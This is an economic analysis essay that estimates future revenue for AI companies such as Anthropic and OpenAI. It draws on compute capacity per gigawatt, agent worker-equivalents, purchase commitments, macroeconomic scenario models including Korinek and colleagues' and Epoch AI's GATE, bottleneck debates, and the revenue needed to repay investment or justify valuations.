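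Anthropic's capacity has to be estimated from its spending. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. If the building cost is spread over five years, the owner needs about $8.5 billion a year to cover both, before interest and profit. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft suggest a higher price. OpenAI paid roughly $16 billion in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts. That works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt, though some of the money may not have been for computing.

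Anthropic's spending in the third quarter would rent 3 to 4.6 gigawatts at $8.5 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. That implies revenue of about $15 billion to $22 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with OpenAI's $11 billion. Anthropic's figure is higher partly because it books its cloud sales gross and has fewer consumers who use its models for free.

### How many agents the chips could run

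Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated capacity in terms of work instead of electricity. They started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The estimate has three steps:

1. Project how much of this memory suppliers will ship from 2025 through 2027.
2. Work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory could supply.
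3. Multiply by the number of agents that each chip can run at once.

The chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on today's most capable models. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model, such as the one behind Claude Code. It runs 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. That gives 140 million to 700 million worker-equivalents, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, or 8 billion worker-equivalents.

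A worker-equivalent measures hours, not finished work. An agent's hourly output depends partly on its speed. NVIDIA describes a test, also using DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which each agent had to run at 20 or 60 tokens a second. That is 72,000 or 216,000 tokens an hour, far more than a person could write, but an agent may use many of them on a failed attempt.

The revenue this capacity could bring in depends on the price ratio. For an employee who earns $80,000, a ratio of 0.05 gives $4,000 a year and a ratio of 0.2 gives $16,000.

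| Share of capacity that serves customers | Worker-equivalents | Revenue at $4,000 each | Revenue at $16,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28 million to 140 million | $110 billion to $560 billion | $450 billion to $2.2 trillion |
| 50% | 70 million to 350 million | $280 billion to $1.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion to $5.6 trillion |

Li and Bye get $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion with only 20% of the capacity because they use current prices for metered access to models. If the low ends of their ranges are paired with each other, and likewise the high ends, a worker-equivalent costs between $38,000 and $93,000 a year at those prices. Many employers could hire a person for that. An agent can do more in an hour than a person, so it might still be worth that price for some work, but probably not for tens of millions of jobs. Li and Bye warn that demand may not grow fast enough, which would leave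 a glut of agents.

The estimate also assumes that agents work through nights and weekends. Among Ramp's customers, AI use still follows the working week. If every agent worked only 40 hours a week, all the revenue figures in the table would fall by about three-quarters. Jobs that can wait until the evening and customers in different time zones would fill some of the idle hours.

### What is possible by 2028 and 2030

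The AI chips sold by the start of 2026 needed a little over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by The Decoder. Planned spending gives a rough idea of how much more computing capacity will follow. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud firms' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects $7.6 trillion of AI investment from 2026 to 2031, according to R&D World. Spending would reach that total if it started at $700 billion and grew by about 24% a year.

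If each gigawatt costs $38 billion and comes online a year after the money is spent, the world would have about 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2028 and 115 in 2030. These estimates are optimistic because some of the money goes to maintenance and leases, and some chips will wear out.

AI companies won't get all of the available computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers' models. The table uses revenue of $10 billion and $20 billion per gigawatt, close to what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

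| Year | World AI capacity | AI companies use half, at $10 billion per GW | AI companies use half, at $20 billion per GW | AI companies use all of it, at $20 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50 GW | $250 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| 2030 | 115 GW | $575 billion | $1.15 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

The slower of the two growth paths requires revenue of $450 billion at the end of 2028 and about $700 billion at the end of 2030. Half of the world's computing capacity could generate that much at Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt. The faster path requires $900 billion and $1.76 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic could reach those figures only by using most of the world's AI chips or by earning more from each one.

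The leading AI developers could take a larger share of the world's computing power for a few years. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the leading developers had half of the total and kept quadrupling, they would use all of it in under four years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production.

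Li and Bye's estimate of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion is far above any figure in the 2028 row. Spread over 50 gigawatts, it comes to $52 billion to $106 billion per gigawatt, roughly 2.5 to 10 times what AI companies earn per gigawatt now. The chips could do that much work. But Li and Bye assume that prices stay at today's level while the supply of agents multiplies, whereas OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt stayed flat as its chips improved. The lower figures in the table are therefore a better guide to revenue, unless customers start paying for much more valuable work.

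### Anthropic's purchase commitments

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. These commitments show how much revenue the company is preparing for.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Revenue per year at $1.72 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | $122 billion |
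| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $202 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion | about $30 billion | about $52 billion |

The first two rows add up to the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030. The $202 billion is close to the $200 billion in annual sales that Anthropic reportedly aims for by then. Anthropic can order more, so the $202 billion isn't an upper limit. The last row is small mainly because few firms now sign contracts for the late 2030s.

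Announced deals lead to a similar estimate. inter.capital lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027 through 2031, and a $15-billion-a-year contract with SpaceX that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At the prices above, the SpaceX contract would cover 1 to 2 gigawatts, bringing the total to around 10 gigawatts. At $15 billion to $22 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, that capacity supports $150 billion to $220 billion a year.

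Anthropic may have committed to too little computing for the coming year, or too much. If it earns $194 billion, the highest of the three earlier cases, it will need about $113 billion of computing at its recent ratio of computing spending to revenue. That is $42 billion more than it has committed to, and it would have to buy the rest at short notice, probably at high prices. If it earns only $82 billion, its $70.7 billion of commitments will leave $11 billion for staff and all other expenses. Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, which means Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

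Anthropic's customers have not made commitments that match its own. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning that most of its revenue depends on usage and that long-term contracts cover little of it. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

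### How efficiency gains loosen the limit

The same amount of electricity and money produces more AI work each year. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports that its GB300 systems run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 systems, but this is the best result on one test.

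Efficiency matters most in the substitution scenario. Suppose the world has a billion knowledge workers who earn $25,000 on average, matching the lower wage bill of $25 trillion. If an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person, doing half of their work would take the equivalent of 500 million workers. The chips shipped through 2027 could supply the equivalent of 28 million to 140 million if a fifth of them served customers, so capacity would have to grow 3.6-fold to 18-fold. That would take one or two years if capacity grew 4.6-fold a year. If it only doubled each year, it would take two to four years, so limited computing capacity would delay the replacement of professionals, but probably by less than a decade.

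The price also has to cover the cost of serving. At a gross margin of 73%, today's price of $38,000 to $93,000 per worker-equivalent would include $10,000 to $25,000 of serving costs, so a company that charged $4,000 would lose money on the best models. If serving costs fell as fast as efficiency improves, by 1.8-fold a year, they would reach $4,000 in about two to three years.

More work brings in more revenue only if prices fall more slowly than capacity grows. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of ability fell by 71% a year. If prices fell that fast while capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, the most that companies could earn would rise by only a third. If prices fell by 17%, as the average price that customers paid did, it would rise 3.8-fold.

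### How revenue pays for more chips

AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing, which brings in more revenue by letting them serve more customers and train better models. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar it earned, and each dollar of computing brought in $1.72. At that ratio, 58 cents of computing brings in one dollar, so spending at the same rate only maintains revenue. To grow revenue by half at the same ratio, Anthropic would have to spend 87 cents on computing for each dollar it now earns.

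The firms that build the data centres need even more money from outside. At a rent of $8.5 billion to $13 billion a year, the owner of a gigawatt earns $7.6 billion to $12.1 billion after running costs. Recovering the $38 billion it cost to build therefore takes three to five years. An owner who reinvested all of those earnings in construction could expand by 20% to 32% a year. AI capacity has been more than tripling each year, so most of the money must come from elsewhere, such as cloud firms' other businesses, loans and new shares.

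That money is becoming harder to find. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

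Anthropic's finances support that view for now. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Rubio-Licht attributes the company's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter largely to computing costs, but the operating loss, which includes those costs, was only $567 million. Nearly all of the net loss must have come from items outside normal operations. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $62 billion before fees, enough to pay for nine to eleven months of the company's coming commitments.

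Spending more money can't speed up chip production much in the short term. Epoch AI found that in 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. They used only about 12% of advanced processor production. Chipmakers could therefore shift processor production from phones and laptops to AI, but there is almost no memory or packaging left to shift. Making more AI chips requires new memory and packaging factories.

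Power could also hold back construction. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Reaching 115 gigawatts by 2030 would take the equivalent of about 95 more such sites. Some of Anthropic's planned data centres would run on gas, and the company has warned investors about risks to the pipelines that would supply them.

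More chips raise revenue only if customers want to use them, so a lack of demand would break the loop even if money, chips and power were plentiful. In April, Axios reported that the industry couldn't buy enough computing to meet demand, and Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter. OpenAI's position looks different. It has told investors that it has far more computing than Anthropic, as taekim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, but its run rate stayed at about $50 billion from September to November.

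## When AI changes the size of the economy

The formula revenue = W × s × a × p fixes the wage bill, W, at what the work would cost without AI. This works while AI does a small part of the work. If AI did half of all knowledge work, it would change wages, output, prices and what people spend their money on. An estimate that ignores these changes can be wrong by a factor of two or more, in either direction.

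### A two-sector example

Suppose households spend $100 a year, half on office services such as accounting and insurance, and half on care such as nursing and childcare. One unit of either costs $1, nearly all of which goes to wages. AI then takes over office services completely, and their price falls to 10 cents a unit. Care still needs people and still costs $1.

How spending changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers swap one thing for another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold fall in the relative price of office services raises the amount people buy, relative to care, by only √10, or about 3.2 times. Few people want ten sets of accounts. If total spending stays at $100, the share that goes to office services is

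share = √x ÷ (√x + 1)

where x is their new price as a fraction of the old one.

| Price of office services | Spending on them | Units bought | Spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $50 | 50 | $50 |
| 10 cents | $24 | 240 | $76 |
| 1 cent | $9 | 909 | $91 |
| 0.1 cents | $3 | 3,065 | $97 |

At 10 cents, office services shrink from half of all spending to less than a quarter, although people buy almost five times as much of them. Households put the money they save toward care. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors where productivity barely rises take up a growing share of spending. AI Frontiers gives health care, education and government as examples.

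AI sellers would earn about $25, half of the $50 that people used to spend on office services. Multiplying the old $50 wage bill by the price ratio of 0.1 gives only $5, because it leaves out the extra work that people buy at the lower price.

Office services' share of spending shrinks as their price falls only if the elasticity is below 1. At 1, they would keep half of all spending at any price. At 2, their share would rise to 91% when the price fell to 10 cents. This could happen if, for example, people could replace much of their care with cheap AI services. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and reports that published estimates of the elasticity between different kinds of work fall on both sides of 1.

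### Anthropic's scenario model

Korinek and colleagues wrote that paper for Anthropic, which published it in September 2026. Their model covers the US economy up to the start of 2030. It separates cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers, from all other occupations, which AI doesn't directly affect in the model. Each scenario consists mainly of five inputs.

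| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Two more inputs set how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how quickly other employers advertise new jobs. All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of work and people used it for a tenth of that.

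In the substantial scenario, the model turns the inputs into output roughly as follows:

1. AI can affect 30% of work and people use it for 40% of that, so they do 12% of all work with AI.
2. Labour earns 60% of the economy's income, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%. (The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, for a 57% gain.)
3. Automated work needs computers and other capital in place of people. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI, which adds about another 5% to output.

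GDP is therefore about 8% higher than on the no-AI path, on which it grows by 2% a year. The dollar figures below, in 2025 prices, come from the interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
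| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Wage bill of cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario.

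### Wages and labour's share

In the extreme scenario, the economy is almost a third larger, but workers as a group earn only 0.5% more than they would without AI. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital, because when AI automates a task, the whole wage for that task goes to whoever owns the machines, even if the saving is small. People in jobs that AI can't do earn much more, because a richer economy creates more demand for their work and few people are available to do it.

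The wage bill of cognitive jobs falls by 31%, so an estimate based on the payroll figures for 2030 would be almost a third too low. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay in these jobs adjusts slowly, each year closing half the gap to the level at which everyone would have work. If pay adjusted immediately, it would fall 42% below the no-AI path in the extreme scenario, and few cognitive workers would be unemployed. AI companies would then be competing with accountants and programmers who cost little more than half what they would without AI.

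The split of income between workers and owners depends on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, if the supply of capital were very limited, GDP would be 21.3% above the no-AI path and the average wage would fall by 9.2%. If it were unlimited at today's cost, GDP would be 43.3% higher and the average wage 30.1% higher.

Labour's share may already be lower than the model's starting point of 60%, which is a conventional long-run value. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that it reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, though the two figures probably cover different parts of the economy.

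### From GDP to revenue

Without AI, US GDP would be about $33.5 trillion at the start of 2030. The yearly gain in each scenario is its GDP minus that figure, and AI companies' revenue is 25% of the gain, the share they are assumed to capture.

| Scenario | Gain in US GDP | Revenue at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $0.5 trillion | $0.13 trillion |
| Substantial | $2.8 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Extreme | $10.9 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

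The 25% share is slightly above the 20% that a few close rivals might receive. With a 10% share, the three results would be about $0.05 trillion, $0.3 trillion and $1.1 trillion. Worldwide revenue could be up to 3.7 times the US figures if AI had the same effect everywhere.

The modest result already looks too low because it is almost the same as OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate in October 2026. That run rate includes sales abroad, but assuming half of it comes from American customers, US revenue would only have to double in just over three years to reach the modest result. Unless growth nearly stops, either AI will add more to GDP than the modest scenario allows or sellers will receive more than a quarter of the gain. Some of the economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic also thought this scenario understates what is visible in the data.

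Multiplying a GDP gain by a capture share gives only a rough estimate of AI revenue. Suppose a firm pays $25 for AI that does $100 worth of labour, and $15 of that payment covers chips and electricity that could have produced something else. The displaced worker finds a job where she produces only $40. The economy gains $40 from her new work and loses the $15 of resources, so GDP rises by $25. A capture share of one quarter would put the AI company's revenue at $6.25, but its revenue is $25. The method is rough because revenue has to cover the seller's costs, while the GDP gain is what remains after subtracting the value of the resources AI uses and the output lost when workers move to less productive jobs.

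The model's own equations allow another estimate, based on what buyers would spend on automated work. In the extreme scenario:

1. American workers would earn about $20 trillion without AI. AI works alone on 90% of the 30% of work that people do with AI, or 27%, which would have cost $5.4 trillion in wages.
2. A productivity gain of 123% means that AI does this work for 45 cents per dollar of wages. The usual formula would therefore give $2.4 trillion.
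3. Because the economy is larger and the work is cheaper, buyers want about 1.8 times as much of it. Demand for capital also pushes its cost up to about 52 cents. Together these raise spending to roughly $5 trillion.

The same calculation gives about $1.6 trillion for the substantial scenario and $0.35 trillion for the modest one. These figures cover payments to everyone who supplies the automated work, including cloud firms and chipmakers, but not payments for AI that only assists people. AI companies that sold finished work directly could record most of the money as revenue. The extreme result depends on a price near 50 cents per dollar of wages, which is far more than sellers could charge if several companies offered equally good systems.

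Limited computing capacity is another reason to doubt the extreme figures. At today's revenue per unit of capacity, the data centres of 2030 would probably bring AI companies no more than about $1.2 trillion worldwide. Korinek and colleagues don't distinguish computing from other capital, so a shortage of chips can't slow growth in their model.

The model also leaves out any fall in demand. Nolan points out that it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether people can afford to buy it. With nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, households might cut their spending, and firms with fewer customers would need less AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model omits this, as well as political responses, financial crises and advances in robotics.

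Other reviewers thought the model might be too cautious about innovation. Even in its extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Discoveries in the model also don't improve AI itself, because the scenario fixes AI's abilities in advance.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model in which AI's abilities depend on how much the world invests in them. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and the model works as a loop:

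1. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software.
2. Developers use part of the computing to train AI that can do more kinds of task. The rest runs "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task equals the computing assigned to it divided by the computing needed to match one person.
3. People, digital workers, machines and natural resources produce the world's output.
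4. Some of that output pays for more chips and research, and the loop starts again.

The tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much the economy can grow, because they complement the tasks it can do. A hospital with unlimited AI diagnosis still needs people to perform surgery. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), represents this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. In its equations, the limit rises faster as AI takes on more tasks. At the default elasticity of about 0.6, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks could raise the economy's total labour input at most 2.5-fold, even if everyone it displaced moved to the remaining tasks. At 50% of tasks the limit is 5.8-fold, and at 90% it is about 345-fold.

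In Potlogea and Ho's model (*AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025), world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do 50% to 70%. With extra obstacles, such as investors who doubt that full automation is possible and workers who can't change jobs, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

The default settings also give results too extreme to take literally. World growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The best level of AI investment for 2025 comes out at $25 trillion, about 36 times what the largest cloud firms are spending in 2026. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so in the model, reaching full automation even a few years sooner would justify enormous investment. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they can't fully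 explain why actual investment is so much lower. Epoch AI says the model's results are not its own forecasts.

GATE can't produce a revenue estimate directly because it has no prices, wages or competing companies. A single imaginary planner decides how much to invest so that households are as well off as possible. The model can show how large the economy might become, but a forecaster would have to assume separately how much of the output AI companies could sell and at what price.

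The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publication, objected that the relationship between people and AI never changes in it. An AI that starts as an expert's assistant might later replace or supervise the expert, and new tasks might appear for people to do. Mowshowitz, in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, criticised the model for omitting regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which matter most if AI doesn't improve explosively. The hosts of Empiricrafting's podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were astonished by the 23% figure.

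A reader commenting on *On Not Feeling the AGI* raised the objection most relevant to revenue, that GATE excludes Baumol effects between different goods. GATE includes bottlenecks between tasks, but all the tasks go into one general product, so households can't shift their spending from cheap office services to expensive care, as they do in the two-sector example.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the model was far too conservative. He argued that its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works much faster or better than any person. Even its most aggressive preset was much slower than the path he considered most likely.

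### The dispute over bottlenecks

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers. The highest forecasts usually assume that AI will do research. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but the number of AI researchers could grow as fast as computing capacity. If they made discoveries faster than new ones became harder to find, the economy's growth rate could rise each year. AI Frontiers gives an example in which growth is 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth.

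Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote Anthropic's model, doubts this will happen soon. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his example of computing. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. One such link is deciding which matrix to invert, which a person still has to do even though computers can do the inversion almost instantly.

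Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti tested this idea against US data. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they find that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their talk. But an unlimited supply of software would make the economy only about 2% richer, because software is a small part of what the economy needs and everything else would stay scarce.

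This leads to forecasts of very slow change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. If US GDP without AI kept growing at 2% a year, a 4% gain would be about $1.6 trillion in 2040. At a capture share of 25%, AI companies would earn $0.4 trillion a year from American customers, less than in the substantial scenario in 2030.

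In Jones's fastest scenario, AI makes productivity improve everywhere as quickly as it has in computer chips, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

Bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth in theory. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and others in which growth can accelerate without limit if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Anton Korinek helped develop that model, so the two economists named first on Anthropic's paper have written influential work on opposite sides of this question. They disagree largely about speed, because a bottleneck lasts only until AI can do the task that causes it. The substitution scenario removes many bottlenecks in office work but few in physical work.

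The history of computing supports Jones, but is weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job. With earlier computers, people still had to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. An AI system that also made those decisions would remove a human step that remained through 50 years of faster chips.

### Why dollars become a poor measure

If the US economy grew by 30% a year for five years from $33.5 trillion, it would reach about $124 trillion. If AI sellers received 24% of all spending, as in the two-sector example when office services cost 10 cents, they would earn $30 trillion. If they received 3%, as when those services cost 0.1 cents, they would earn less than $4 trillion, even though AI would do far more work.

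Growth also becomes hard to measure. When the price of office services falls to 0.1 cents, households go from consuming 50 units each of office services and care to consuming 3,065 units of office services and 97 of care. At the old prices, the new consumption is worth $3,162 and the original $100, so the economy has grown 32-fold. At the new prices, the new consumption is worth about $100 and the original about $50, so the economy has only doubled. Statistical agencies limit this problem by averaging the two methods and updating prices every year, but prices could change enormously within a year if growth were this fast.

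Revenue would also depend on the central bank. The two-sector example assumes that total spending stays at $100, so average prices fall as office services get cheaper. At 10 cents, output grows about 2.4-fold if we average the two methods. A central bank that wanted to keep average prices stable would have to let total spending rise to about $240. AI sellers would then receive $58 instead of $24 for the same work. Anyone making a forecast for a fast-growing economy therefore has to state which year's prices they use, as Anthropic does with its GDP figures.

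Some of AI's value never appears in revenue or GDP. If someone writes a will with a $20 AI subscription instead of paying a lawyer $1,000, measured spending falls by $980 even though she gets the same will. She may spend the savings elsewhere, but the AI company's revenue is only $20. With prices falling this fast, the share of work done by AI, or the number of hours it replaces, would measure AI's importance better than AI companies' revenue.

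## Checking an estimate against investment, valuations and past forecasts

Readers can check an estimate of future AI revenue against the revenue needed to repay the industry's spending, the revenue needed to justify its share prices, and the accuracy of earlier forecasts. Published estimates of the revenue needed to repay the spending range from $650 billion to $6 trillion a year. Anthropic's share price in early December 2026 implies that the company alone will have revenue of about $690 billion a year by 2031. Past forecasts have missed by a factor of three or more in little over a year, and were more often too low than too high.

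### Revenue that would repay the spending

Required revenue depends on how much companies spend on data centres, how long the equipment lasts, what return investors want, and the margin. The margin here is the share of revenue left to pay for the data centre after all other costs, such as electricity, staff and taxes. The formula is the one banks use for mortgage payments, divided by the margin:

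required revenue per year = spending × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) ÷ margin

where r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the equipment lasts.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, its investors want a 10% annual return, and its margin is 50%. It needs $26.4 billion a year to repay them with that return. Only half of its revenue is available for this, so it needs revenue of $53 billion a year.

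| Change to the example | Required revenue per year |
|---|---|
| None | $53 billion |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | $80 billion |
| Equipment lasts 8 years | $37 billion |
| Investors want 15% | $60 billion |
| Margin of 30% | $88 billion |

The formula doesn't account for demand, so the company would need $53 billion a year even if it had no customers. The requirement is proportional to spending, regardless of demand. If the industry spent $700 billion a year, about what the largest cloud firms are spending in 2026, for five years, it would need $1.85 trillion a year by the end under the example's assumptions.

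### The published versions

David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, published the best-known early version in September 2023. Nvidia was selling AI chips at a rate of about $50 billion a year. Cahn doubled that to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin, which brought the needed revenue to $200 billion. In *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), he repeated the calculation with expected chip sales of $150 billion and got $600 billion. Using generous assumptions, he estimated the industry's revenue at about $100 billion, which left a gap of $500 billion.

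Cahn's totals are what one year's chips must earn over their working life. They equal the revenue the industry needs each year only if it spends the same amount every year. They also leave no profit for the cloud firms. Applying his last step, which doubles the figure, to $700 billion of spending would give $1.4 trillion.

JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that investors would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the AI investments it expected through 2030. It compared this to charging every iPhone user about $35 a month.

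In September 2025, Bain estimated that AI buildouts would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. It based this on expected data centre investment of more than $500 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*. That investment is about 25% of the required revenue, the same ratio as in Bain's 2026 estimate of $6 trillion. The required revenue tripled in a year because expected investment tripled.

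| Estimate | Published | Required revenue | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | September 2023 | $200 billion over the life of one year's chips | Chips are half of the cost, users earn a 50% margin |
| Sequoia | June 2024 | $600 billion over the life of one year's chips | The same |
| Bain | September 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | Spending is about 25% of revenue |
| JPMorgan | November 2025 | $650 billion a year, indefinitely | 10% return on investment through 2030 |
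| Bain | September 2026 | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Spending is 25% of revenue |

Banks' and consultants' figures can differ partly because they assume different periods for investors to recover their money. A $5 trillion investment that never wore out would need to earn $500 billion a year to return 10%. If investors had to recover their money within five years and earn the same return, it would need to earn $1.3 trillion a year. Neither amount includes running costs.

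The estimates also count different kinds of revenue. IT Brief New Zealand describes Bain's $2 trillion as new cloud revenue, which goes to the firms that run data centres. Bain could account for $1.2 trillion of that by assuming that companies move their computing budgets to the cloud and reinvest the savings from using AI in areas such as sales and research, which left a shortfall of $800 billion.

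Bain expected AI to need 200 gigawatts by 2030, so earning $2 trillion would require $10 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI already earned more than that in 2025, at about $11 billion per gigawatt. The difficulty is finding customers for 200 gigawatts, when OpenAI had less than two gigawatts of capacity.

theCUBE Research's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) forecasts nearly $4 trillion of cumulative capital spending and just under $2 trillion of cumulative revenue by 2030, with break-even around 2032. The forecast compares spending directly with revenue, but some of the revenue has to pay for electricity and staff, so the real break-even would come later.

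Required revenue is most useful for testing whether a forecast is consistent with the investment it assumes. Customers might spend $240 billion to $720 billion a year in the diffusion scenario. That couldn't repay investment of $1.5 trillion a year, so anyone who expects this scenario should also expect companies to build far fewer data centres than Bain projects.

But the industry can miss its required revenue and still grow. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than they could sell. Many went bankrupt, and new owners bought their networks cheaply and used them to carry growing internet traffic. Someone who bought a data centre for a fifth of its original cost would need only a fifth of the revenue to repay the purchase. Epoch AI notes that if revenue arrives too slowly to cover the debts, a boom can turn into a bust even if the technology eventually proves valuable.

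### Revenue implied by a share price

Shares in a company are worth buying if its future value, discounted to the present, is at least what they cost today. With no dividends and no new shares, the revenue needed after ten years is

revenue = present value × (1 + r)^10 ÷ sales multiple

where r is the return investors want (the discount rate) and the sales multiple is the company's value at that point divided by its yearly revenue. A mature company with a net margin of 24% and a share price of 21 times earnings is worth about five times its sales. A multiple of eight would require higher margins or continued fast growth.

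| Yearly return | Sales multiple in 2036 | Revenue needed for $1.5 trillion | Revenue needed for $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | $780 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| 10% | 8 | $490 billion | $650 billion |
| 15% | 5 | $1.21 trillion | $1.62 trillion |
| 15% | 8 | $760 billion | $1.01 trillion |

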